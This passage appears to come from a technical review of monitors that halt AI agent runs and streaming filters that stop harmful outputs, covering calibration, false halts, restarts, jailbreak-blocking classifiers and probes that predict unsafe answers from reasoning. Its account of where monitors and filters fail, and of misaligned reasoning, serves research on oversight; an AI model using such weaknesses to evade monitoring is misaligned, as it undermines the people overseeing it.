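| Arithmetic | 95.8% | 97.2% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.6% | 15.9% | 11.7% |

The ideal cut is just before the first marked error, and a cut's distance from it is measured as a share of the solution's length. In a test on six datasets, a scoring method with a higher AUROC for individual steps sometimes kept less of the solution. One high score near the beginning is enough to discard everything after it but hardly affects the AUROC.

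Having another model finish the kept part improved accuracy over the best alternative in five of eight combinations of model and dataset. With a DeepSeek model on arithmetic, accuracy was 85.0%, compared with 78.8% for the whole-solution rule. Among solutions that were originally wrong, repair was 5.7 percentage points more accurate than starting from the question alone when CROP cut before the first error, but 20.1 points less accurate when the kept part still contained an error.

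CROP works on finished solutions, but where it cuts a solution depends only on the scores up to the cut. If each score uses only the text so far, the same rule could stop a solution while the model is writing it, with the same guarantee.

### What exchangeability requires

All these conformal guarantees assume that the calibration runs and the new run are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent runs by the same model on tasks from the same source are exchangeable. Steps within a run may depend on each other in any way. But ten attempts at each of ten tasks are not equivalent to 100 exchangeable runs when the next task is new, because attempts at the same task resemble each other.

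A change in the mix of tasks can break the guarantee, even if the model and the monitor stay the same. Suppose a threshold halts 2% of the good runs on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones. If one good run in six is on a hard task, the overall rate is 5%. If half of them are, the rate rises to 11%. Even when the mix doesn't change, a threshold that meets the 5% limit overall can still halt 20% of the good runs on hard tasks. Cheung and colleagues likewise found higher risk in long solutions and on harder problems.

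A new model changes the scores. Lee and colleagues calibrated a conformal rule with Qwen3-8B on AIME problems and applied it to other models and datasets. The guarantee no longer held, and the threshold was often so conservative that it wasted tokens. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which monitors robots, calibrates on familiar tasks and tests on new ones. It describes exchangeability between them as approximate, and supports this by showing that the scores of successful runs look similar on both. This similarity is reassuring, but it doesn't restore the guarantee.

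Tuning the monitor on the calibration runs also breaks the guarantee. According to *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), developers who change the checking policy need to compute new scores from complete runs under the new policy. They may reuse the old calibration examples only if they did not use them to choose that policy.

### The missing outcomes of halted runs

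Once a monitor is in use, nobody sees how the halted runs would have ended. Raghu and colleagues extend TPS to runs with unknown outcomes by averaging the scores for success and failure, weighted by the value of the last prefix. They assume, among other things, that for a given task, when a run stops is unrelated to when its outcome would have become known. A fixed step limit can satisfy this assumption, but a monitor that stops runs because they look likely to fail violates it. For a similar reason, they excluded the 192 of 500 WebShop runs that ended in malformed output.

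Their simpler version of the score sets the value of the last prefix to zero when that value is unknown. Using it to score a monitor's own halts would be circular, because every false halt would count as correct.

Retraining the predictor only on runs that weren't halted also biases it. Suppose 500 coding runs go through each module in the two-module example, and the monitor halts all those in the wrong module. The remaining 500 succeed 90% of the time, so a predictor retrained on them would give a new run a starting value of 0.9 instead of 0.6. Counting the halted runs as failures would give 0.45.

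Repeatedly recalibrating the threshold on runs that the monitor did not halt increases false halts. The successful runs in that group all have lowest scores above the old threshold, so a new threshold set to halt 5% of them must be higher. After ten rounds, the monitor would halt 40% of all successful runs, even though each calibration appeared to meet the 5% limit.

The remedy is to let a random sample of flagged runs finish. Suppose 50 of the 500 flagged runs continue and 15 of them succeed. Each of the 50 represents ten flagged runs, so an estimated 10 × 15 = 150 flagged runs would succeed. Adding the 450 successes among unflagged runs gives 600 successes, and the correct rate of 0.6. Halting every flagged run would therefore stop an estimated 150 of 600 good runs, a false-halt rate of 25%. Raghu and colleagues name this kind of *inverse-probability weighting* as a possible extension of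 their score.

The method is unbiased because the random draw is independent of the outcome. If D is 1 for a flagged run that may finish and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that D = 1, then

E[D · Y / p | h] = V(h) and Var(D · Y / p | h) = V/p − V²

At V = 0.3 and p = 0.1, the variance per flagged run is 2.91, compared with 0.21 if every run finished. The standard error of the overall success rate rises from 0.012 to 0.039. The estimate f + D · (Y − f)/p can avoid part of this increase by starting from a forecast f and using the finished runs only to correct it. With f = 0.3, the standard error falls to 0.033. A poor forecast would increase the variance but not cause bias.

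The monitor should draw only once per run, at the first flag. If it drew again at a second flag, only one run in a hundred would get past both, and that run would need a weight of 100. The developer also has to record the probability and apply the weights whenever it uses the data for retraining or calibration. Letting a tenth of the flagged runs finish gives up about a tenth of the savings if the flagged runs are of similar length.

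Continuing a run to learn its outcome is reasonable when a bad ending only wastes tokens, but not when an agent might delete a customer's data or send a harmful message. A developer could finish such runs in an isolated copy of the environment, but the results would describe behavior in the copy, which may differ from behavior in the original. If some prefixes are too dangerous to continue, their probability of being continued, p, is zero, and weighting cannot make up for the missing outcomes. The developer then has to estimate the false-halt rate for those prefixes from simulations or human review, or assume one.

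## Halting agents in mid-run

Suppose 100 agent runs are equally long and 60 of them would fail. A monitor checks every run at its halfway point, catches 40% of the failures and wrongly stops 5% of the successes. It therefore halts 24 failing runs and 2 of the 40 that would have succeeded. Each halt saves half a run, so the monitor saves 13% of the tokens.

*StopLoss* gives a formula for whether such a trade lowers the cost per solved task. Let g be the share of the execution cost that halting avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and r the share of successful runs that the monitor halts. The cost per solved task changes by the factor

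(1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

which is below 1 only if g > m + r. With a free monitor, the factor in the example is 0.87/0.95, or 0.92, so each solved task costs 8% less. If the same alarms came after 80% of the run, they would save only 5.2% of the tokens, and the cost per solved task would hardly change. After 20% of the run, they would save 20.8% and lower it by 17%, but forecasts that early are usually less accurate.

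The sums also depend on what replaces the 26 halted runs:

| What follows a halt | Tokens used, in full runs | Tasks solved | Runs per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100 | 40 | 2.50 |
| Nothing | 87 | 38 | 2.29 |
| A fresh attempt that succeeds 40% of the time | 113 | 48.4 | 2.33 |
| A fresh attempt that succeeds 10% of the time | 113 | 40.6 | 2.78 |
| A model that costs three times as much and succeeds half the time | 165 | 51 | 3.24 |

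Fresh attempts must succeed 7.7% of the time to make up for the two false halts, and 28% of the time to keep compute at 2.5 runs per solved task. The 40% success rate in the table is optimistic, because a monitor mostly halts runs on hard tasks.

### Ending benchmark runs early

False halts do the least damage when an agent is run only for its score and nobody needs its answer. A single pass over SWE-bench Verified cost $715 to $935 with three leading models in mid-2026, and developers repeat it after every change to an agent. Much of each run may not affect the score. *EarlyEval* describes a 45-step run in which the agent made its only code change, a correct one-line fix, at step 23 and spent the remaining steps on further tests.

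*EarlyEval* stops a run as soon as the predicted probability of either success or failure reaches its threshold, and records the predicted outcome as the score. On SWE-bench Verified, with both thresholds at 0.95, it saved 26% of the steps, 33% of the input tokens and 29% of the output tokens. The agents' measured success rates changed by 1.1 percentage points on average, and 13 of the 16 agents kept their rank. Thresholds of 0.75 saved 63% of the steps but changed the success rates by 4.1 points.

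Some errors cancel out here, because wrongly predicting success raises an agent's score and wrongly predicting failure lowers it. At 0.75, the success predictor alone would have changed the scores by 5.8 points on average. Even so, the paper recommends halting runs early only during development and using complete runs for published scores.

Only the failure predictor would help someone who needs the finished fix. At a threshold of 0.95, it halted 14.4% of the runs, was correct in 96.7% of those cases, and saved 15.4% of the steps. That is a good result, but the predictor was trained on other agents' runs on the same benchmark, so part of its accuracy probably comes from recognising tasks that most agents fail. That would not work for a new bug.

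### Small monitors for live agents

Wang and colleagues built FailFast, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that monitors coding agents. Its input is the bug report, the agent's last eight steps and the latest step that produced a patch. They trained it to predict both the final outcome and the share of the originally failing tests that now pass, which they measured by replaying the recorded commands and testing the unfinished patches. They also trained it to score successful runs above failed runs of the same task at a similar stage.

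From the 20th step on, a logistic regression combines both predictions with the step count, and the monitor halts the run once enough steps have raised an alarm. These were the results for the model Qwen3.6-27B, over five runs on each of 100 test tasks:

| Target for false halts | Failures caught | Halts that were correct | Tokens saved | Tokens saved by a rule that sees only the step count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
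| 5% | 30.5% | 76.1% | 20.4% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 45.5% | 69.7% | 28.0% | 22.1% |
| 25% | 68.3% | 58.8% | 49.0% | 33.7% |

At the 5% target, the monitor halted 13.4% of the runs but saved 20.4% of the tokens, since failed runs tend to be longer. By the formula above, the cost per solved task falls by about 16%. At the 25% target it falls by a third, but the agent solves 80 fewer tasks in 500 runs. Minimizing the cost per solved task is therefore a poor goal for anyone who needs the tasks solved.

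*StopLoss* needs no replayed tests. Its monitor consists of five fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters each, which read the step count and the three latest actions with their results. They do so at tool steps 5, 8, 11 and so on. Every such window from a failed run has the label "abort", and windows from successful runs have the label "continue" or, near the end, "deliver". The run stops when the average probability of "abort" reaches a threshold, which the researchers set on successful runs with a target of 5% false halts. They tested the monitor on SWE-bench Verified and on three code repositories from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with costlier runs:

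| Benchmark and acting model | Successes kept | Failures caught | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 0% | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.2% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

The first saving comes from six correct halts among 119 failures. In the third row, the monitor halted 40 of 144 runs that would have solved their tasks, a false-halt rate of 27.8%, even though it used the same threshold as in the first row and ranked runs about equally well. Successful runs on Pro are longer, so the monitor checks them more times, and their scores may also have shifted.

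A more accurate monitor can cost more to run than it saves. Claude Opus 5, used as a judge of Sonnet's runs on Verified, had the highest AUROC in the study, 0.747. Its halts avoided 16.0% of the execution cost, but its checks added 44.9%, so the cost per solved task rose by 35%.

Another approach is to label the step where a run goes wrong. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find the first serious uncorrected error in each failed web-agent run. They labelled only the prefixes from that step onwards as failing. At a threshold of 0.5, their monitors wrongly stopped about 28% of successful runs, compared with 87% to 93% when every prefix of a failed run was labelled as failing.

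Part of that improvement is automatic, because fewer failure labels lower the scores, so fewer runs cross 0.5. The labels also change what the scores estimate, which is no longer the chance of failure that a halting rule needs. A fairer measure fixes the rate of false halts, meaning the share of successful runs that are stopped. With that rate at no more than 5%, the monitor that combined all the signals caught about 20% of the failures after the labelled error, and with it at no more than 20%, the monitor caught 41%.

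### Restarts that keep the earlier edits

After an alarm, a *cold restart* makes the same model start again from scratch. RestartSmart, the second half of the system by Wang and colleagues, discards the conversation but keeps the code changes. Written summaries of the old attempt tended to lead the new one into the same faulty reasoning. Before restarting, RestartSmart lets the agent finish its current edits, waiting until five steps pass without another one. The restarted agent can inspect, apply or discard the saved changes, which come with a warning that they are unverified.

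With Qwen3.6-27B and the 25% target, the monitor halted 194 of 500 runs. The published rates correspond to the following counts:

| After the alarm | Lost, of 80 halted successes | Rescued, of 114 halted failures | Solved overall | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halting, for comparison | – | – | 66.6% | – |
| Cold restart | 22 | 23 | 66.8% | 18.2% |
| Restart with earlier edits | 7 | 33 | 71.8% | 43.8% |

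The cold restart rescued almost exactly as many runs as it ruined. Keeping the edits solved 25 more tasks than the cold restart did, and 15 of those were from runs that would have succeeded if the monitor had not halted them. So keeping the edits helped mainly by repairing false halts.

With halting, the agent solved 26 more tasks than without it, but used extra tokens equivalent to 219 average runs. That is more than eight runs per additional task, compared with 1.5 runs per solved task without halting. The additional tasks are harder, so this may still be a reasonable use of tokens.

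### Shortening training runs

In reinforcement learning, halting a run that would have succeeded gives the model a wrong reward, though no user loses a solution. *Divergent Paths* presents Precog-RM, which judges an unfinished run by comparing it with finished attempts at the same task. Precog-RM separately averages the vectors that represent successful attempts and those that represent failed ones. The predicted chance of success depends on which average is closer to the unfinished run. For a new task, Precog-RM needs a few labelled attempts but no further training.

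The researchers used predicted outcomes to halt attempts early while training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on retail customer service tasks, with a group of 16 attempts per task. An attempt stops when its predicted chance of success is above θ or below 1 − θ, and the predicted outcome becomes its reward. The most cautious setting, with θ = 0.8 and four attempts in each group always running to the end, saved 10.1% of the computation. The resulting model solved 35.6% of the test tasks, compared with 35.0% after ordinary training.

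The saving rose to 47.3% and the success rate fell to 31.9% when finished attempts by another model were available from the start and no attempts were exempt from halting. The untrained model solved 20.8%, so this setting kept 78% of the improvement. The paper notes that 31.9% is within one standard deviation of the baseline, but with three training runs per setting, a real loss of three points would be hard to detect.

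Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, shorten PPO training on mathematics problems, where the model uses no tools. Their rule needs no separate monitor. At each token, it measures how much less likely the sampled token was than the model's first choice, and smooths this normalised gap over recent tokens into a number z_t. Generation stops when

z_t > β · max(v(h_t), 0.2)

where v is the critic's score. A stopped response receives a reward of −1, and β adjusts itself so that about a quarter of the responses stop early.

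With a 7-billion-parameter model, ESPO used 22% fewer tokens than PPO and raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 71.2% to 73.2%. On AIME 2024 it reached 46.3%, compared with 45.3% for PPO and 42.4% when the same share of responses was stopped at random, so it matters which responses are stopped. Stopping based on the critic alone gave 44.0%, and the token gap alone gave 44.8%. Both are below PPO, so neither signal seems reliable by itself. In a test with a smaller model, 2.7% of all responses met the stopping rule but would have been correct. If the rule stops a quarter of responses, about one in nine of those stopped would have been correct.

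### When continuing beats restarting

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of cold restarts. It analysed 147,002 recorded coding runs in four settings, each a combination of a model and an agent program. The main decision point was 20,000 tokens, when nearly all runs were still active. In the largest collection, the agent had run a test by then in 88% of the active runs and had edited code in 33%.

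In that collection, adding counts of the agent's actions to features of the bug report raised the pooled AUROC from 0.57 to 0.61. But the within-task AUROC was 0.49 to 0.50 in all four settings. A classifier trained only on differences between attempts at the same task reached 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.51. An adapted version of FailFast's monitor also reached 0.50 (0.48 to 0.51) on 32,406 attempts. These narrow intervals suggest that such predictors had little or no signal to use. The results were no better on easy tasks than on hard ones. In the largest collection, the within-task AUROC of the action counts rose to 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, when only 23% of the runs were still active.

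Srinivasan and colleagues then replayed the recorded attempts under a shared budget. Suppose the limit is 75,000 tokens and a rule halts an attempt at 20,000. The replay replaces it with another recorded attempt at the same task, which counts as solved only if it succeeds within the remaining 55,000. One rule halted the half of the active runs with the lowest predicted success, and another halted the same share at random. The table gives the share of attempts that ended in a solved task:

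| Setting | Always continue | Restart by score | Restart at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5-122B | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5-122B | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

In the two Qwen3.5 settings, the scores beat random choice although they could not tell good attempts at a task from bad ones. To explain this, Srinivasan and colleagues split the difference into a choice of task and a choice of attempt. Let C_i be 1 if attempt i solves its task within the budget when it continues, and let G_i be the chance that a replacement does so with the remaining tokens. Restarting attempt i changes the expected number of solved tasks by v_i = G_i − C_i. Let D_i be the probability that the score-based rule halts attempt i, minus the same probability for the random rule. The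 difference in success rates is then

Σ_t (n_t / N) · D̄_t · v̄_t + (1/N) · Σ_t Σ_i (D_i − D̄_t)(v_i − v̄_t)

Here N is the total number of attempts, n_t is the number of attempts at task t still active at the decision point, and a bar marks an average over those active attempts. The first sum is the effect of halting more often on some tasks than on others. The second is the effect of choosing which attempts to halt within each task.

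Suppose half of all attempts are at an easy task, where continuing succeeds 80% of the time and restarting succeeds 60% of the time. The other half are at a hard task, where the rates are 10% and 5%. Always continuing solves 45% of tasks. Halting and restarting a random half of the attempts at each task solves 38.75%, while halting and restarting only the attempts at the hard task solves 42.5%. Halting by task is therefore 3.75 points better than halting at random, even though it doesn't distinguish between attempts at the same task, but it is still worse than always continuing.

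The real data followed this pattern. The choice of task contributed between −0.70 and +1.75 percentage points, and the choice of attempt between −0.11 and +0.24. The contribution from task choice can be negative because halting mostly on hard tasks stops fewer runs that would have succeeded, but also makes the replacement runs less likely to succeed.

Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the replay with four token limits and seven halting thresholds, for both rules and all four settings, giving 224 configurations. In 216, continuing was better than restarting on tasks solved, tokens used or both, and worse on neither. Seven were exact ties. In the remaining one, restarting solved 0.003 percentage points more of the tasks but used 376 more tokens per attempt.

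The total of 216 slightly overstates the evidence. Half of the configurations had limits of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens. At those limits, 91% to 100% of the runs were too long to finish in the tokens left after a halt, so restarts had almost no chance. The limits of 75,000 and 100,000 tokens were a fairer test, and continuing beat restarting in 111 of those 112 configurations.

### Why the results differ

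The two studies of coding agents largely agree about cold restarts. Wang and colleagues gained only 0.2 points from them at the 25% target, even though every new attempt had a fresh budget. When attempts share a token limit, the tokens already spent turn that small gain into a loss. The replay did not test restarts that keep earlier edits, so it doesn't contradict the improvement from 66.6% to 71.8%.

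Halting a hopeless run without restarting it saves tokens whether the monitor has recognised a bad attempt or merely a hard task, and FailFast and *StopLoss* count halts across all tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues object that a monitor that only recognises hard tasks is a task filter that acts 20,000 tokens too late, since a filter could reject those tasks before the agent used any tokens. Their objection is convincing if hard tasks can be recognised in advance. But in their largest collection, the features of the bug report alone had an AUROC of only 0.57, so some of the difficulty may become visible only once the agent starts work.

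Timing and training labels may explain more of the gap. FailFast waits for 20 steps and then checks every step, while the adapted version made one check at 20,000 tokens and was trained only on final outcomes. At the 5% target, FailFast caught 30.5% of failures with both the bug report and the recent steps, 26% without the bug report, and 23% without the recent steps. It evidently uses what happens during the run, though recent steps can also reveal which task the agent is working on. Its within-task AUROC would show how much its predictions depend on the attempt itself.

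Precog-RM suggests that examples from the same task help. Its AUROC within tasks was 0.78 to 0.95 on complete runs in customer service, function calling and simulated medical diagnosis. Halting at a threshold of 0.9 stopped 45% of unfinished customer service runs with 84% accuracy and saved 20% of the steps. Predictions for unfinished medical diagnosis runs were close to chance. Examples from the same task are available to a developer training a model, who has many attempts at each task to compare, but not to a user with a new bug.

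With a fixed budget, choosing tasks well helps more than halting runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated that halting adds a further benefit only if the monitor's within-task AUROC is about 0.84 or higher. A company that has to attempt every task can still save tokens with a cautious monitor, if it accepts that some of the halted runs would have succeeded.

### When an accurate critic does harm

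A monitor can also intervene without ending the run. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested a small critic that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning, up to three times per run. On HotpotQA, even the best variant of this intervention lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to 38.5%. GLM-4.7 stayed at 70.3% with the best variant, and Qwen3-8B fell from 57.0% to 54.7%.

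Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, q the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. The success rate changes by

p·q − (1 − p)·d

so intervening helps only if p > d / (q + d). In a pilot with Qwen3-8B on the household tasks of ALFWorld, q was 12% and d was 56%, which puts the limit at 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. In the full test on 202 tasks, the best variant raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend such a pilot with 50 tasks before any deployment. It is a sensible precaution, but where only a tenth of the runs succeed, the estimate of d rests on very few of them.

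The high AUROC comes from pooled steps of only 21 test tasks, so it may partly reflect how well the predictor recognises hard tasks. But better prediction would not remove the problem, because the agent also has to make good use of the interruption. Wang and colleagues found that SWE-PRM, a method in which Claude Sonnet 4 comments on a coding agent's errors, raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B by 4.2 points but lowered that of the stronger Qwen3.6-27B by 3.2.

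### Which agents these results cover

FailFast's tests used Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3 Flash as agents, and *StopLoss* used GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents in *EarlyEval* included Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The evidence against cold restarts comes from three open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-480B, Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

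A stronger agent can make halting less worthwhile, even if the monitor is just as accurate. With the rates from the opening example, a monitor that acts halfway through saves a larger share of the tokens than it loses of the solved tasks only if more than 14% of the runs fail. If only 10 of 100 runs fail, it halts an average of 4 failures and 4.5 successes, which saves about 4% of the tokens and loses 5% of the solved tasks. Intervening in a run also becomes riskier, because more of the runs would have succeeded without it. However, stronger agents take on longer tasks, where a single correct halt can save far more tokens. It is unclear whether their failures on such tasks become visible early enough.

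## Halting harmful outputs before they are finished

A failed run mostly wastes tokens, but a harmful one can do damage that halting can't undo. Here, Y = 1 means the output contains something harmful, and a filter halts the output when the filter's score is too high. What the score should estimate depends on when the harm would happen.

### Harm so far, harm by the end and harm soon

A filter's score can measure whether the text so far is harmful, or it can estimate the chance that the finished text will be harmful. Suppose two answers about pesticides begin with the same harmless paragraph, then one gives advice on safe storage and the other gives advice on poisoning someone. If both endings are equally likely, the paragraph's value V(h) is 0.5. A filter that scores only the text so far lets the paragraph through, but a filter that predicts whether the finished text will be harmful and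 halts at 0.4 stops both answers, including the one about safe storage.

An agent may do harm long before its run ends, so a better quantity for agents is the *near-term risk*, the chance of a harmful action within the next k steps:

R_k(h_t) = P(harm in steps t + 1 to t + k | h_t)

Suppose three agents each have 100 steps to go:

| Situation | Harm so far | Risk in the next 5 steps | Chance that the finished run contains harm |
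|---|---|---|---|
| About to delete files that may be the only copy | No | 20% | 20% |
| Routine work with a 0.2% risk at every step | No | 1% | 18% |
| Has leaked a password and has nothing risky left to do | Yes | 0% | 100% |

A rule based on the last column would halt the third agent first, although halting it prevents nothing, and would treat the other two almost alike. But the first agent needs to be halted now, while a monitor that checks every five steps can let the second continue and check it again later. The window k should therefore extend to the time when the next check could take effect. Unlike V, the near-term risk is not a martingale. For example, if an agent is due to deploy its code at step 50, R_5 will predictably jump at step 45.

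### One label for a whole output, a score for every token

Chatbots usually show their text as they write it, so a filter that waits for the full answer acts too late. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a language model to score another model's output after every token. They generated synthetic training examples using a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. Each example is labelled 1 if the complete output is harmful and 0 otherwise. The loss is the cross-entropy between this label and the score p_t at each token, summed over all tokens, so the best fit is V(h) for the mix of outputs in the training data. That mix differs greatly from real use. If half of the training outputs are harmful, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the output will be harmful. If only 1 output in 10,000 is harmful in real use, the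 same evidence gives odds of about 1 to 1,100 by Bayes' rule. Developers therefore have to set the halting threshold by testing.

A halt also can't be undone, so one high score matters more than many low ones. To reflect this, Sharma and colleagues gradually replaced p_t during training with the highest score up to token t. Suppose a harmless output gets the scores 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The ordinary loss is 2.6, but the running maximum raises it to 7.0, because the false alarm counts again at every later token. Training with the maximum from the start can be unstable, since it corrects only the highest-scoring token.

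The complete system also has a classifier for the user's input. Sharma and colleagues chose the two thresholds that caught the most *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points in longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats. The system blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts when guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an additional 19 of 5,000 ordinary conversations (0.38%) and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. An earlier prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

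The successor system needs less compute because it reuses the guarded model's own activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a linear probe on these activations with a different loss. They point out that the ordinary loss would push the score towards 0.5 for a harmless opening that harmful and harmless exchanges share, like the paragraph about pesticides. Their loss therefore uses the same kind of weights as *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, which favour the positions that look most harmful. A position's weight is proportional to exp(z), where z is the probe's log-odds of harm, averaged over 16 tokens. In a harmful exchange, a position with log-odds of −4 has about 1/3,000 of the weight of one with +4. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no increase in loss, provided that it scores the later harmful content highly.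 In a harmless exchange, the same weights put nearly all of the loss on the most suspicious position, which strongly discourages false alarms. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, weighting and averaging each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best.

A score of 0.5 for the shared opening would be a correct forecast of the finished text. The filter can safely ignore that forecast only because it scores every token and can still halt the output when the harm begins. An agent may do all of its damage in a single action, so a monitor for agents needs the forecast.

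### Labels for the point where harm begins

Another approach is to label the token at which an output becomes harmful. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an automatic method that combines both targets:

1. Cut a harmful response after each token and let several language models continue it.
2. Mark the token if at least 85% of the continuations turn out unsafe or controversial.
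3. Ask a large language model whether the text up to a marked token is already unsafe, without guessing what comes next.
4. Take the first token that passes both tests, and label it and everything after it as harmful.

The continuations are used to estimate V, and the judge assesses the text so far. Using the continuations alone would place the start of the harm too early, because even a harmless opening often leads to a harmful answer when the request is harmful.

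The streaming version of Qwen3Guard flags a response only when two tokens in a row look unsafe, so a single mistaken score doesn't stop the response. On English responses, the versions that read the full text had F1 scores of 82 to 84, and the streaming versions scored 1.9 to 2.8 points lower. F1 is the harmonic mean of *precision*, the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and *recall*, the share of harmful responses that are flagged. The streaming versions avoid the repeated reading needed to check an unfinished response with a full-text filter. Sending a 1,024-token response to such a filter after every 32 tokens would make it read 16.5 times as many tokens as reading the response once.

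Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM) with simpler labels. A language model marked harmful sentences in 29,000 responses, and every noun, verb or other content word in those sentences counted as harmful. SCM learns from these labels and from a label for the whole response. An extra loss connects the two:

−ln(1 − c + c · m)

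Here c is the score for the whole response and m is the highest score of any token. If c is 0.9, the loss is 1.66 when m is 0.1 and 0.09 when m is 0.9. The loss hardly penalises the opposite mismatch, where a token scores as suspicious but the whole response scores as harmless, so the other labels have to prevent that.

SCM halts a response once it has flagged k tokens, which need not be consecutive. As k rises from 1 to 10, precision increases from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall falls from about 0.99 to 0.91. Li and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on complete responses works poorly on unfinished ones. With 7 billion parameters, such a classifier wrongly halted 37% of harmless responses, compared with 2.3% for SCM.

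SCM's F1 for harmful responses was 97 on the test set made with its own labelling method, but Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, measured an average of 74.5 on three outside benchmarks. The streaming versions of Qwen3Guard averaged 74.6 to 77.0. NExT-Guard needs no token labels. It finds internal features of an existing full-text filter that are more active on unsafe examples, and halts the output when their weighted sum is too high. It averaged 84.3, but its lead came from one benchmark, where it scored 88.8 and the best other streaming filter scored 63.7. On the other two, it was 3.4 points behind and 0.2 points ahead.

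### How much text gets through

A system can correctly halt an output after the user has already seen harmful text. Sharma and colleagues cut each blocked output at the token where the score crossed the threshold, then checked whether the text a user would already have seen was harmful. Their system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, but in 117 cases (1.17%) that text was harmful.

Some of the delay comes from the software around the filter. In the test of the prototype, an error let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an output. Averaging scores also adds delay. If the log-odds jump from −4 to +4 when the harm begins, a 16-token average takes eight tokens to reach zero. A provider can make up for such delays by showing the text a few dozen tokens late.

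In about 86% of 813 responses, the filter Qwen3Guard first flagged harm in the same sentence that people had marked as its start. Reasoning is harder to judge because it is long and informal. In about 67% of 569 outputs that included the model's reasoning, the filter detected unsafe content within 128 tokens.

SCM stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average, and half of them within the first 10%. To see whether such halts come too early, Fang and colleagues had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses. SCM and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard often halted before that token, which Fang and colleagues attribute to overreacting to keywords. That may be right, but all of these responses did become harmful, so a monitor that accurately predicted the finished text would also have halted them early. Measuring how often the monitors halt harmless responses with the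 same keywords could distinguish the two explanations.

### Predicting an unsafe answer from unfinished reasoning

A reasoning model may think for thousands of tokens before it answers, which gives a monitor time to act before the user sees anything. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested how well the reasoning predicts whether the model will comply with a harmful request or refuse it. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, made the model answer from there, and used the benchmark's classifier to label the answer safe or unsafe.

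They then compared predictors that read the reasoning with a linear probe on the model's activations. The table gives F1 scores for recognising safe answers, the rarer kind, with the 7-billion-parameter model s1.1:

| Predictor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing at the base rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT, a small text classifier trained for the task | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
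| The benchmark's harm classifier, applied to the reasoning | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Linear probe on activations | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The text can be misleading because a model may reason that a request is illegal and then comply anyway. In a smaller test of 60 examples, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and human readers. People who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none, apparently because they picked up irrelevant patterns such as length.

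The probe's advantage is less clear on two DeepSeek reasoning models. It had the highest F1, but a harm classifier applied to each paragraph had a larger area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a single threshold. A better threshold for the classifier might therefore remove much of the probe's lead in F1.

Predictions improved steadily as the probe was given more of the reasoning, from an F1 of about 50 with none of it to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Chan and colleagues conclude that reliable prediction requires about half of the reasoning. An F1 of 50 before any reasoning is well above guessing, so the request alone is a useful predictor of the outcome, much as task difficulty is for coding agents.

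Probes trained on immediate answers also predicted later answers better than probes trained specifically to look ahead. Chan and colleagues infer that whether a model will comply is often determined early. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that reason in hidden states instead of words, where the signal of misaligned reasoning is concentrated in the first positions. Both results come from small models. Those that Chan and colleagues tested had also received no safety training for their reasoning, so the signal may differ in current commercial models.

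### Why most halts can be wrong

Harmful outputs are rare in ordinary use, so even an accurate filter mostly halts harmless ones. Suppose 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful outputs and wrongly halts 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million outputs, the numbers are:

- 100 harmful outputs, of which the filter halts 95
- 999,900 harmless outputs, of which it halts about 1,000

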